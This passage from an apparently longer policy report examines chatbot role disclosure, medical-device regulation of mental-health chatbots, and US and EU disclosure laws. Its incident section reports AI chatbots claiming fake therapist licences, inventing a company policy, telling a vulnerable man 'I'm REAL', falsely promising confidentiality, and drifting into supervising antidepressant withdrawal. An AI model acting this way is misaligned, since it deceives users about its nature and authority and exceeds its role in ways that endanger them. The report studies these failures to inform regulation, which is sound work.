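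Companies can also undo a disclosure with their own advertising. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon found that the company behind Woebot, a mental health app, told visitors to its website that the product should not replace clinical care. On the same site, the company promised "therapeutic solutions" and pointed out that traditional care is not always available when people need it. A visitor could reasonably conclude that the app was a substitute for clinical care.

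*Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) extends the argument to general-purpose chatbots, citing seven lawsuits against OpenAI that no court had yet decided. The paper argues that a chatbot that remembers what users confide and agrees with them can seem like a therapist even if no one has called it one, and that users easily ignore disclaimers.

There is little evidence on how common the misconception is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only two articles that mentioned it. In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, some students believed that AI could offer therapy similar to a professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice". This shows that some people who are asked for their opinion of AI therapists hold the misconception, but it doesn't show how common it is among users.

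### The case against disclosure

Roles in conversation are rarely distinct. Manzini and colleagues expect the same user to treat an assistant as an adviser at one time and as a confidant or coach at another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect many conversations to cross domains. When Petra writes that she feels hopeless and that it isn't just the job, she is talking about her work and her mood at once. If she and the chatbot are working out its role together as they talk, any label it announces will be partly wrong, and it will have made a decision alone that was partly hers.

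The best reply is that a disclosure doesn't have to name a role. "I can't check on you tomorrow" is true whether the chatbot is advising Petra or counselling her, and it tells her something she needs to know. Changes in what she can expect are fewer and easier to identify than changes of role. The objection defeats a rule requiring a label on every turn, but the chatbot still has a duty to explain important changes in what she can expect.

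Stating a role can also make a system seem more qualified than it is. If the chatbot told Petra, "I'm now speaking as your counsellor", she would have a new reason to believe it, even though the statement would not make its advice more reliable. Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, warns that a confident, empathetic style already leads users to mistake conversational AI for a competent adviser. Giving a model a professional persona can also make it less likely to acknowledge that it is an AI. In tests reported in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of responses without such a persona and in 36.2% with one.

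Bélisle-Pipon would restrict words like "coach" and "confidant" to regulated products. A chatbot could then describe what it does without claiming a title. This only partly solves the problem, since even "I can help you put this into words" implies some skill at doing so. The objection therefore still applies to wording, and a company should not let its chatbot claim anything the company can't support.

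Disclosure may also interrupt someone in distress. Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for AI companions. Frequent reminders that the relationship depends on programming and payment may leave users feeling that their friend "doesn't really care about them". Without reminders, users may believe that it does care and reveal more than they otherwise would. Bélisle-Pipon accepts the interruption and recommends that in high-risk conversations the system state that it is an AI and refuse to validate what the user says. To a suicidal person, this might feel much like the brush-off that the lonely user received.

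The dilemma is less severe if the statement is about what the system can do instead of what it is. "I can't phone anyone for you, so who could be with you tonight?" states a limit while offering help. Only experiments can show whether people hear it that way. Until then, the objection is a good one against stock warnings and timed reminders, but a weaker one against a sentence written for the particular conversation.

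The objection about burden applies even to a perfectly worded disclosure. Telling Petra that the chatbot can't be her friend leaves her to protect herself when she is lonely and has nobody else to confide in. The company decides how warm the chatbot is, what it remembers and whether it encourages her to come back. Once the company has disclosed the role, it can also argue that she knew the risks. Earp and colleagues advise users to learn about the limits of the systems they use, but concede that people differ greatly in the time and resources they have for this.

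Disclosure to the public can put the burden back on the company. Earp and colleagues suggest that regulators could require makers to declare what role each system is for, possibly with guidelines for performing it properly. Users would be surveyed regularly about what role they think the system has. If many users of a "career coach" took it for a therapist, the company would have to explain why. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that makers could still leave things out of their declarations or manipulate them. The objection shows that disclosure should not replace other duties, but it gives no reason to withhold the information from Petra.

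Finally, an AI may not be able to hold a human role. Sedlakova argues that human concepts change meaning when people apply them to AI. For example, trusting a therapist partly means relying on someone who is responsible for their conduct and can justify it and apologise for it. A chatbot can produce the words of an apology, but it is doubtful whether they mean anything. If an AI cannot hold a human role, "I'm speaking as your adviser" may be misleading even if the advice is good. Sedlakova suggests that companionship with AI might borrow from relationships between humans and animals instead of imitating therapists.

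But people form expectations from how a system behaves, whatever it really is, and Petra's belief that she has a friend matters more if the chatbot cannot be one. Sedlakova also wants clarity about the role AI plays, and would judge each system by the norms of the field it enters, such as honesty and responsibility in psychotherapy. The objection is therefore decisive against a chatbot saying "I'm your friend", but has little force against a plain description of what the system does and its limits.

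### Comparing the remedies

If these replies are right, merely requiring an AI to announce its role would be a poor rule, but users still need to know what to expect. The table shows how each of the four main proposals for meeting that need might have changed Petra's conversation.

| | "I feel hopeless most days" | "Are you my friend?" | "Should I just hand in my notice tomorrow?" |
|---|---|---|---|
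| One fixed role per product (here, careers adviser) | A kind sentence and a suggestion of where to find help | "No, but I can help you with the decision about work" | The same figures as before |
| Disclosure at each change | An offer to listen, with its limits | An offer of company, with its limits | A statement that it is advising again, followed by good or bad advice |
| The user chooses | "Do you want advice, or shall I just listen?" | Whatever she has chosen, possibly "yes" | Advice that depends on the role she has chosen |
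| Duties whatever the label | A question about whether she is safe | Warmth, but no promise that it can't keep | An answer that mentions her four months of savings |

A fixed role is the easiest to check, because an outsider can compare the product with its stated role. Earp and colleagues propose a less strict version with one primary role and a few limited extras, such as a tutor that can encourage a discouraged pupil without becoming a friend. But people don't keep to the stated role. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it for emotional support. A strict tutor would have to turn them away, perhaps as abruptly as the chatbot turned away the lonely user. Many AI companies also want to build general-purpose systems, which have no single role.

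Disclosure at each change of role can stay current throughout a conversation, provided that the system detects the change. Supporters differ on what this disclosure should involve. Earp and colleagues want systems to repeat their intended role and limits when users try to go beyond them, which keeps the system in its original role. Announcing a new role instead allows the system to change roles. Repeating the original role makes sense for a tutor but is hard to apply to a role as vague as "assistant".

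Leaving the choice to users respects their autonomy and suits people who want one chatbot for several purposes. Earp and colleagues would consider letting users decide how far a system mixes its roles. They also raise the possibility that a competent user could authorise an AI in advance to overrule them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. But consent has to be free as well as informed, and Manzini and colleagues warn that emotional dependence can reduce a person's ability to choose freely. The people most attached to a companion would then be the least able to decide whether it should act as one. Letting users choose between advice and a sympathetic ear seems harmless enough, but letting them switch off protection against dependence seems riskier.

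Some duties apply whatever role an AI states, so they protect Petra even if she never reads the label. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers explore tests for emotional dependence and never design assistants to create it, for example by having them claim to have missed the user. They suggest the norms of therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance, as a possible template. Bélisle-Pipon goes further, calling for firm refusals on self-harm, caps on heavy use, and human supervisors who can take over in a crisis. Supervision would do the most to provide what a chatbot lacks compared with a trainee therapist, but it would be expensive for a general-purpose product and would put off people who confide in a machine because no human is listening.

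Universal duties also have limits, because a duty that suits one role can be wrong for another. In the lonely user's case, a duty to discuss loneliness would be wrong for a maths tutor, and a duty to refuse would be wrong for a mental health screener. Earp and colleagues make a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which groups educational systems by use. A tutor for young children may foster dependence, while a system for adult learners may mainly raise questions about transparency and fair access.

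The most defensible arrangement is probably a minimum set of duties for every chatbot, with further duties that depend on the role its maker has declared. Every chatbot would have to take danger to life seriously, avoid encouraging dependence, and make no promises it can't keep. These duties would have ruled out "I'm always here for you" without requiring Petra to understand roles. She would still have needed to be told, when she first mentioned feeling hopeless, that nobody would check on her the next day.

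## How medical-device law classifies chatbots by stated purpose

Medical-device law already ties a company's duties to the role it claims for its product. A company that says its chatbot treats depression generally has to give a regulator evidence that the treatment is safe and effective, but it usually doesn't have to submit anything if it sells the same chatbot for companionship.

### How a purpose makes software a device

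Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" (SaMD) for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) reproduces. Under this definition, a chatbot can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Congress narrowed the second criterion by excluding software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Without that exclusion, an app that helps people relax might count as a device, since relaxing slows the heart.

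A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA infers this intent from outward evidence, such as the company's statements and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. This evidence can include the company's knowledge that people are using the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. If the product is an authorised device, however, the FDA won't infer a new intended use solely from the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it in other ways.

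The label "assistant" would suggest a non-medical purpose for Petra's chatbot. But an investigator might also find an advertisement in which a tearful user cheers up, instructions telling the model to use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or an internal report counting the users who talk about depression. A disclaimer in the terms of service saying "not a medical product" therefore isn't conclusive. It still helps the company, because anyone can read it, while most of the evidence of a medical purpose is in the company's own files.

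European law relies even more on what the manufacturer says. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer describes in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in health care, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

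### How regulators sort devices by risk

Once software has a medical purpose, the details of that purpose determine how strict the rules are. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a table that sorts software as a medical device into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
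|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The columns describe how much depends on the software's output. Software treats or diagnoses if people will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives management if it helps decide what to do next, such as who should see a doctor first, and informs management if it only adds to what people know about their options. The rows describe the patient's situation. A condition is critical when accurate or timely care is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. A serious condition also counts as critical if lay people will use the software without support from a specialist.

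The EU has its own classes, and Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation assigns software to them.

- Class IIa is the starting point for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
- Class IIb applies if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- Class III applies if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
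- Class I takes all other software that counts as a device.

Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Makers certify most class I software themselves, but an independent body must assess software in the higher classes.

Suppose a company writes three different app store descriptions for the same chatbot, without changing its model or instructions. The table shows the likely result under each regime if the regulator finds no other evidence of the company's intent.

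| | Companion: "A friend who's always up for a chat" | Stress-relief coach: "Unwind after a hard day" | Treatment: "Treats major depression in adults" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Not a device | Not a device, as a general wellness product | Regulated device, with review before sale |
| International SaMD table | No category, since it has no medical purpose | No category, for the same reason | III with a specialist's support, IV without |
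| EU Rule 11 | Not a device, so no class | Not a device, so no class | At least IIa, and probably IIb or III because depression can end in suicide |

Smaller changes in wording can also affect the classification. If the company wrote that the chatbot "reminds people with depression of the skills their therapist taught them", it could argue that the software only informs the management of a serious condition, which would put it in category I. The chatbot could be having the same conversations under all four descriptions.

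### The FDA's three tiers and its wellness policy

The FDA divides health software into three tiers by risk. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation by the agency's lead on digital behavioural health, gives an example of each. An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and encourage a positive outlook is not a device. An app that offers people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to use when they feel more anxious falls under enforcement discretion. It may well be a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside treatment supervised by a clinician, is a regulated device.

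The daily tip and the daily skill could be the same breathing exercise, but the apps fall into different tiers because the second is for people with a diagnosis. The agency also uses enforcement discretion for software that gives reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction, even though they are not a low-risk group. The risk stays low in that case because the software does so little, whereas a chatbot that can talk about anything has no such limit.

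The boundary of the lowest tier depends partly on the FDA's general wellness policy, which the agency revised on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the policy covers two kinds of low-risk product. The first promotes general health or a healthy activity and makes no claims about disease. The second promotes a healthy lifestyle that may reduce the risk or impact of a chronic condition, if that link is well accepted. "Sleep better" would fit the first kind, and "Good sleep habits may help you live with anxiety" might fit the second.

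The revision was mostly about wearables. It allows some products that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose to count as wellness products, which the FDA had resisted for blood pressure. A product loses that status if either its labelling or its functionality refers to specific diseases, gives treatment guidance, or prompts particular clinical action. A stress-relief coach that tells a user to raise her dose of an antidepressant therefore no longer qualifies, even if its label mentions only relaxation. But someone would have to read the conversations to find this out, and a company that considers its product a wellness app has no duty to submit it for review.

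### What the advisory committee said about a depression chatbot

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI. In the FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, says at the start that the meeting is not about "broadly available generative AI platforms". That excluded the general-purpose chatbots that people like Petra turn to.

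The FDA gave the panel a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would imitate a human therapist to treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy. The hypothetical patient was under stress, intermittently tearful, and had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. The FDA then loosened the conditions step by step. In the first variation, people who already had a diagnosis could buy the chatbot over the counter. In the next, the chatbot would diagnose and treat people without any professional involved. In the last, it would handle several conditions "related to sadness", and its user might feel sad without having a disorder.

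The panel saw benefits in the prescription version, such as earlier access to therapy in rural areas, but thought each variation was riskier than the one before. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression and with strong evidence. They judged the multi-condition version the riskiest. That version is also the closest to what a general-purpose chatbot already does when someone who has never seen a doctor about her mood writes that she feels hopeless.

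Experts on the panel found it hard to separate wellness from therapy. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the panel, thought the over-the-counter scenario sounded more like a wellness app than a therapy device (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). She said the FDA would have to define therapy before regulating such a product. The panel asked for precise definitions that distinguish the two.

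The panel's advice on labelling included all three kinds of disclosure. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members wanted the product to state clearly that it is not a human therapist, which is an identity disclosure. They wanted the label to give the limits of use, as a disclaimer does, along with the intended use, warnings about overuse, crisis information, data use, and evidence that the product works. They also suggested automated reminders of the device's "role and scope", for example that it is for a particular condition and a set period, which is close to a role disclosure.

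Some of those present doubted that telling users would be enough. Bhatt asked Nicholas Jacobson, who led development of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, whether reminders that a chatbot isn't human stop people from treating it as one. Jacobson replied that Therabot continuously signals that it is a tool. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the panel, said that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces, and that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do. It would take experiments to settle whether reminders are enough.

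The FDA had acknowledged in its briefing that the mixture of devices and wellness apps confuses users. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association proposed a public list of FDA-cleared mental health tools. Such a list would help people who think to check it. Slingshot AI makes Ash, an app that supports people with stress and relationship problems. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the panel, asked how the company separates wellness from medical use and informs its users. Hull, the company's psychologist, said that Ash repeatedly tells users, before and during use, that it cannot diagnose and that they must combine it with professional care.

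These disclaimers show how odd the wellness category can become. An app for everyday stress would have little need to insist on professional care if its maker expected only users with everyday stress. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the panel that the FDA's distinction is flawed because the categories overlap and vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Zuckerman also expected patients who avoid therapy to ignore warnings, and the FDA's scenario involved such a patient.

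### What regulators have done since

The FDA's main step since the meeting has been to publish a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It covers generative AI in all medical devices and places each function on two scales: how independently the function acts, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. On the first scale, a risk score is at the low end, telling a patient to go to an emergency department is further along, and treating the patient without supervision is at the far end.

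Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes the FDA's concern about role drift, in which a chatbot starts by giving general information and becomes more directive as the conversation goes on. For example, a user might ask what an antidepressant does and, ten messages later, get advice on how to stop taking it. One test the FDA is considering would check whether a device stays within its scope over many turns, including when a user tries to manipulate it emotionally. A device could also fail by refusing too much, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account of the FDA's paper.

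Innolitics also reports the FDA's view that adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer does not make it less directive. This is a sound principle. The FDA would look past the disclaimer to what the chatbot told the user when assessing a device's risk, even though, under the intended-use rule, it treats a disclaimer as evidence of what the maker intends when deciding whether a product is a device.

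The FDA's discussion paper does not address that earlier decision. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, another law firm, criticises the FDA's paper for not explaining which generative AI functions count as devices. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance years later.

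More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, published its report *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the FDA was still planning its policy in early November 2026. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page on an app maker's website, reported 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. None was for a generative AI product that treats or diagnoses a mental health condition.

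In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, including changes to Rule 11 that would put some software in lower classes. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to it. In the same month, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened a call for evidence for a national commission on regulating AI in health care. The agency's February 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology considers both a product's functionality and its intended purpose. Under that guidance, a simple digital leaflet about depression can fall outside device law, while software that tailors treatment to the user is likely to fall within it. A product must still have a medical purpose, so the guidance doesn't cover a chatbot that its maker sells purely for companionship.

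### Why a maker might choose the companion label

Device law classifies a chatbot mainly by its prescribed role, but the chatbot can help or harm people only through the role it enacts. This matters when the two differ. In the app-store example, a depressed user receives the same replies from the "friend" as from the "treatment", but only the "treatment" has been tested in a clinical trial.

A company saves a great deal by labelling its chatbot a companion rather than a treatment. For a device that treats a psychiatric disorder, the FDA expects well-controlled trials, usually with a convincing sham version of the software for the comparison group. The maker must also register the device, run a quality system and report certain adverse events after the product goes on sale. The maker of a companion app has none of these duties under device law. Users can also get the app immediately, whereas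 most FDA-authorised digital mental health devices require a prescription.

Choosing the clinical label can also help a product qualify for insurance coverage. In 2025 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, began paying for some computerised behavioural therapy devices, but only those the FDA has authorised. Bradley Karlin, of a federal health research agency, told the advisory committee that insurers favour cleared prescription products and do not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. A chatbot maker that chooses the clinical label therefore takes on the burden of regulation without knowing whether insurers will pay.

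The numbers are consistent with this incentive but don't prove that it works. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, while estimates put the number of mental health apps in the tens of thousands. But many of those apps are mood diaries and meditation timers, whose makers have no clinical role to hide.

The incentive also affects what a chatbot tells its users. The disclaimer "I'm not a therapist" informs Petra, if she reads it, and gives the company evidence that it never intended a medical use. That evidence is useful even if no user reads the disclaimer, which may explain why disclaimers are so often written for lawyers. An honest role disclosure could be riskier for the company, because a chatbot that announced, "I'm now helping you treat your depression", would be stating a medical purpose. A maker worried about device law therefore has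 a reason to let the chatbot drift into counselling without disclosing it.

A disclosure that describes only the chatbot's limits and the ordinary help it offers avoids that problem, because it states no medical purpose. But it won't protect the company if the chatbot then starts a course of treatment, and it shouldn't.

### Whether function should count

Researchers at Data & Society, an American research institute, want regulators to give more weight to what chatbots do. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue from their studies of everyday use that large language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. They add that many developers deliberately describe their products as wellness, lifestyle or companionship tools to avoid device law. In their view,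 if a chatbot "looks like therapy and acts like therapy", a wellness label no longer matches the risk. The two signs they give are simulating clinician-patient interaction and delivering structured psychotherapeutic content.

Sneha Dave, who runs an organisation for young people with chronic illness, went further at the committee's hearing and asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Dave argued that these companions often serve as mental health support without any evidence that they are safe or effective.

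The usual reply is that regulating by use would cover every general assistant. People can discuss depression with any chatbot that answers questions, so every such chatbot would become a medical device because of what its users typed. Atkins, an interviewee in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*, could not see the FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, because medicine is not its intended use. Atkins could imagine the agency regulating a similar product that a company sold to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), its response to the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise insisted that "device" should not include functions outside the statutory definition.

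The worry is partly justified. A diary can help a depressed person, and nobody wants its manufacturer to have to run clinical trials. If device law applied to general assistants, their makers might also have the chatbots refuse to discuss feelings at all, and Petra's fourth message would get only a helpline number. Hull made a similar argument for Ash, saying that well-designed wellness products can help people at low risk and that strict new rules would hold those products back.

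But the reply is a stronger objection to a rule based on any use than to the one Singh and colleagues suggest. Saying "that sounds exhausting" doesn't simulate a clinician or deliver structured therapy, but a six-week programme that challenges a user's negative thoughts and scores her symptoms does, whether its maker calls it a companion or a coach. The FDA could already treat such a programme as evidence of intent, because 21 CFR 801.4 lets it consider a product's design. It would need to be more willing to use that regulation and to examine products that nobody has submitted to it.

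General assistants remain the hardest case even under this narrower test, because many will improvise cognitive behavioural therapy for anyone who asks. The FDA regulates functions, so in principle it could regulate the therapy as a device function without regulating the rest of the assistant, but that is easier when an app has a separate "therapy" button. When the same model produces budgets, sympathy and therapy in the same window, a regulator has no obvious way to separate the therapy from the rest, and the company can truthfully say that it never built a therapy function.

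McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, reported in January that generative AI had largely escaped FDA oversight until then, but that GPT Health was bringing it closer to regulation. For an ordinary assistant, the most workable approach is probably to regulate what the company builds or promotes, such as a structured programme for depression, and to exclude sympathetic replies that the chatbot improvises. Device law would then not cover Petra's conversation, because the chatbot only asked how long she had felt hopeless and talked about her sleep. Any legal duty to tell her the chatbot's limits would have to come from elsewhere, such as consumer law or the state legislatures, some of which have already banned AI therapy.

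## Incidents, lawsuits and laws on titles and companion chatbots

Most laws on the roles a chatbot may claim are less than two years old. Legislators passed many of them after reports of chatbots that called themselves licensed therapists. Some of the best-known problems with chatbot roles, however, involved no false claim about the chatbot's qualifications.

### Tessa, the Instagram therapists, Character.AI and "Sam"

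Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people worried about their eating and body image. Researchers had designed it for a narrow role, taking users through a prevention programme with prewritten replies, and had tested it in a trial with 700 women. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner in recovery from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had told her to weigh herself weekly and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A diet coach might give this advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

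NEDA withdrew Tessa within days. Cass, which ran the software, had added generative AI to it. Cass called this an upgrade that its contract allowed, while NEDA said it had not been consulted. Maxwell's screenshots showed what Tessa advised, but not whether anyone relapsed because of it. Tessa was openly a chatbot, so telling users it was an AI would have changed little. A role disclosure such as "I teach a programme on body image, and I don't give diet advice" would have been false after the change, but it might have helped users notice that something was wrong.

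Meta's AI Studio lets Instagram users build their own chatbots, and some of these have falsely claimed to be licensed therapists. For 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter described themselves to one chatbot as severely depressed and asked whether it had a licence. It claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and over ten years' experience, gave the licence number LP94372, and offered to help the reporter verify it. It also promised complete confidentiality. Most of the therapy chatbots the reporter questioned over several weeks gave similar fictitious credentials.

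The article demonstrates a risk but doesn't identify an injured patient. Meta responded in August 2025, when the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Meta said that it labels its AIs clearly, warns that their replies come from AI, not people, and designs its models to direct users to qualified professionals when appropriate. That answers the charge that the chatbots hide that they are AI, but not the charge that they claim to be licensed. Someone who reads "AI" at the top of the screen and "I am a licensed psychologist" below it has to work out which statement to believe, and may not know that an AI can't hold a licence.

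Character.AI is a role-playing platform where more than 20 million monthly users talk to characters that they or others created. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested five of its most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters for two American consumer groups. The test user was unhappy with an antidepressant. At first the characters discouraged harmful steps such as stopping the drug abruptly. Later, two supported coming off it under the chatbot's supervision and supplied personalised plans for reducing the dose. One also encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. All five told the user that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data with third parties.

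Two characters went from urging caution to managing a prescription while their on-screen labels stayed "therapist" or "psychiatrist". A chatbot's role can therefore change without a change in its label, but five conversations are too few to establish how often this happens.

Character.AI's terms forbid characters that give medical advice. The company has said that every chat carries a reminder that the character isn't a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. Characters with "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names carry an extra warning against relying on them for professional advice. The characters contradict both the identity disclosure and the disclaimer about advice.

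The most prominent lawsuit against Character.AI came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months of using the app. Her complaint alleged, among other things, that the product had passed itself off as a licensed psychotherapist. The company denied liability and argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether a false claim to be a therapist had contributed to the boy's death.

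An AI called "Sam" answered support emails for Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. In April 2025, customers asked why the software kept logging them out, and Sam blamed a nonexistent policy limiting each subscription to one device. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), customers took the reply for an official statement because it came through the company's support channel. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. One of Cursor's founders apologised, confirmed that the policy didn't exist, and said the company would label AI replies. Customers can learn from the label that no person wrote a message, but not whether Cursor will honour it, which mattered more to anyone deciding whether to cancel.

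### What 695 incidents can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues also looked for failures like these in two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and cases that didn't involve a real failure between a system and a person, they were left with 695 incidents. They define "agent" loosely enough to include ordinary chatbots.

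Two of the researchers read 200 incidents, recorded what had gone wrong in each, and grouped the descriptions into types. They revised the types over more than sixteen rounds and ended up with twelve. To check that the definitions were clear, they each classified the same 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on each type ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. An incident could belong to several types.

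One of the twelve is "unclear agent role", which the researchers found in 88 incidents, or about one in eight. It covers users who don't know that they are dealing with an AI and users who don't know what role the AI is playing, which are different problems with different remedies. Another Meta chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address, and he died while trying to get there. He needed an honest answer about whether it was an AI. Cursor's customers also needed to know whether Sam could speak for the company. Because the code combines the two problems, we can't tell from the figure of 88 how many incidents a role disclosure might have prevented.

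The researchers also divided the incidents by autonomy. In low-autonomy incidents, the user took part at every step, as in a conversation. In high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. Of the 88 incidents with an unclear role, 63 were low-autonomy and 25 high-autonomy. In the low-autonomy incidents, the confusion mostly came from what a chatbot said about itself, and the person who believed it also acted on it. High-autonomy incidents could also confuse people who weren't using the system. For example, a bot answered questions on Reddit for about a week, some about suicide, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them.

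An unclear role turned up in 14% of the 453 low-autonomy incidents in the collection and 10% of the 242 high-autonomy ones. This difference doesn't show that conversation confuses people more than autonomous action does. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences of this kind, partly because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the comparison is also between older and newer products.

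The study also cannot be used to estimate how often users mistake a chatbot's role, because the collections record only publicised conversations, not how many took place. They probably favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in total.

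Role drift is especially unlikely to leave a record. Wang and colleagues use a separate code for systems whose behaviour drifts from their intended role or from what the user wants, and it covers 56 incidents. Their examples are conspicuous, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was posting racist messages within sixteen hours. Nobody would have reported Petra's conversation, because the chatbot said nothing outrageous, no journalist heard about it, and Petra doesn't know anything went wrong.

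### Laws that make an AI identify itself

Identity disclosure is the most common legal requirement. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required it since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. That exception might cover a website called "Chat with our AI", but it wouldn't cover a support agent that signs its emails "Sam".

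US states have concentrated on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on them by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as measures against emotional manipulation and dependency.

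New York's law requires the company to tell users when an interaction begins that they aren't communicating with a human, though it needn't do this more than once a day. It must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243 requires a notice only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that the user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it may be time for a break. Experiments have tested whether such reminders change what people do. Even if they do, a reminder every three hours won't help users follow a conversation in which the chatbot changes roles twice in seven messages.

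Utah has a separate law for mental health chatbots, HB 452 of 2025. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before users first use it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The law also offers companies a legal defence if, among other things, they keep a written policy stating the chatbot's intended purposes, abilities and limitations and file it with the state. Such a policy comes close to a role disclosure, but filing it with the state doesn't show it to the users who need it.

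Who gets these notices depends on how each law defines the chatbots it covers. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California defines a companion chatbot partly by its capabilities. It must give human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, so a general-purpose assistant with a memory could well qualify. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and exempts products that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. Five of the laws that start in 2027 cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All of these except Hawaii's have exceptions for business uses, which would usually exempt a support agent like Sam.

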